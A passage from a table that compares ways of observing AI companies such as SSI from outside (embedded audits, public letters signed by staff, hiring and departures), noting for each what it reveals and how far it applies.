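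| Embedded evaluator or audit | Access to staff, computing records and decisions | Only if SSI agrees | Only if the company agrees |
| Public letters | Staff who are willing to sign | Yes, Sutskever signed | Yes, six people signed on the first day |
| Hiring and departures | Public job titles, and leavers who explain why they left | Barely | In part |
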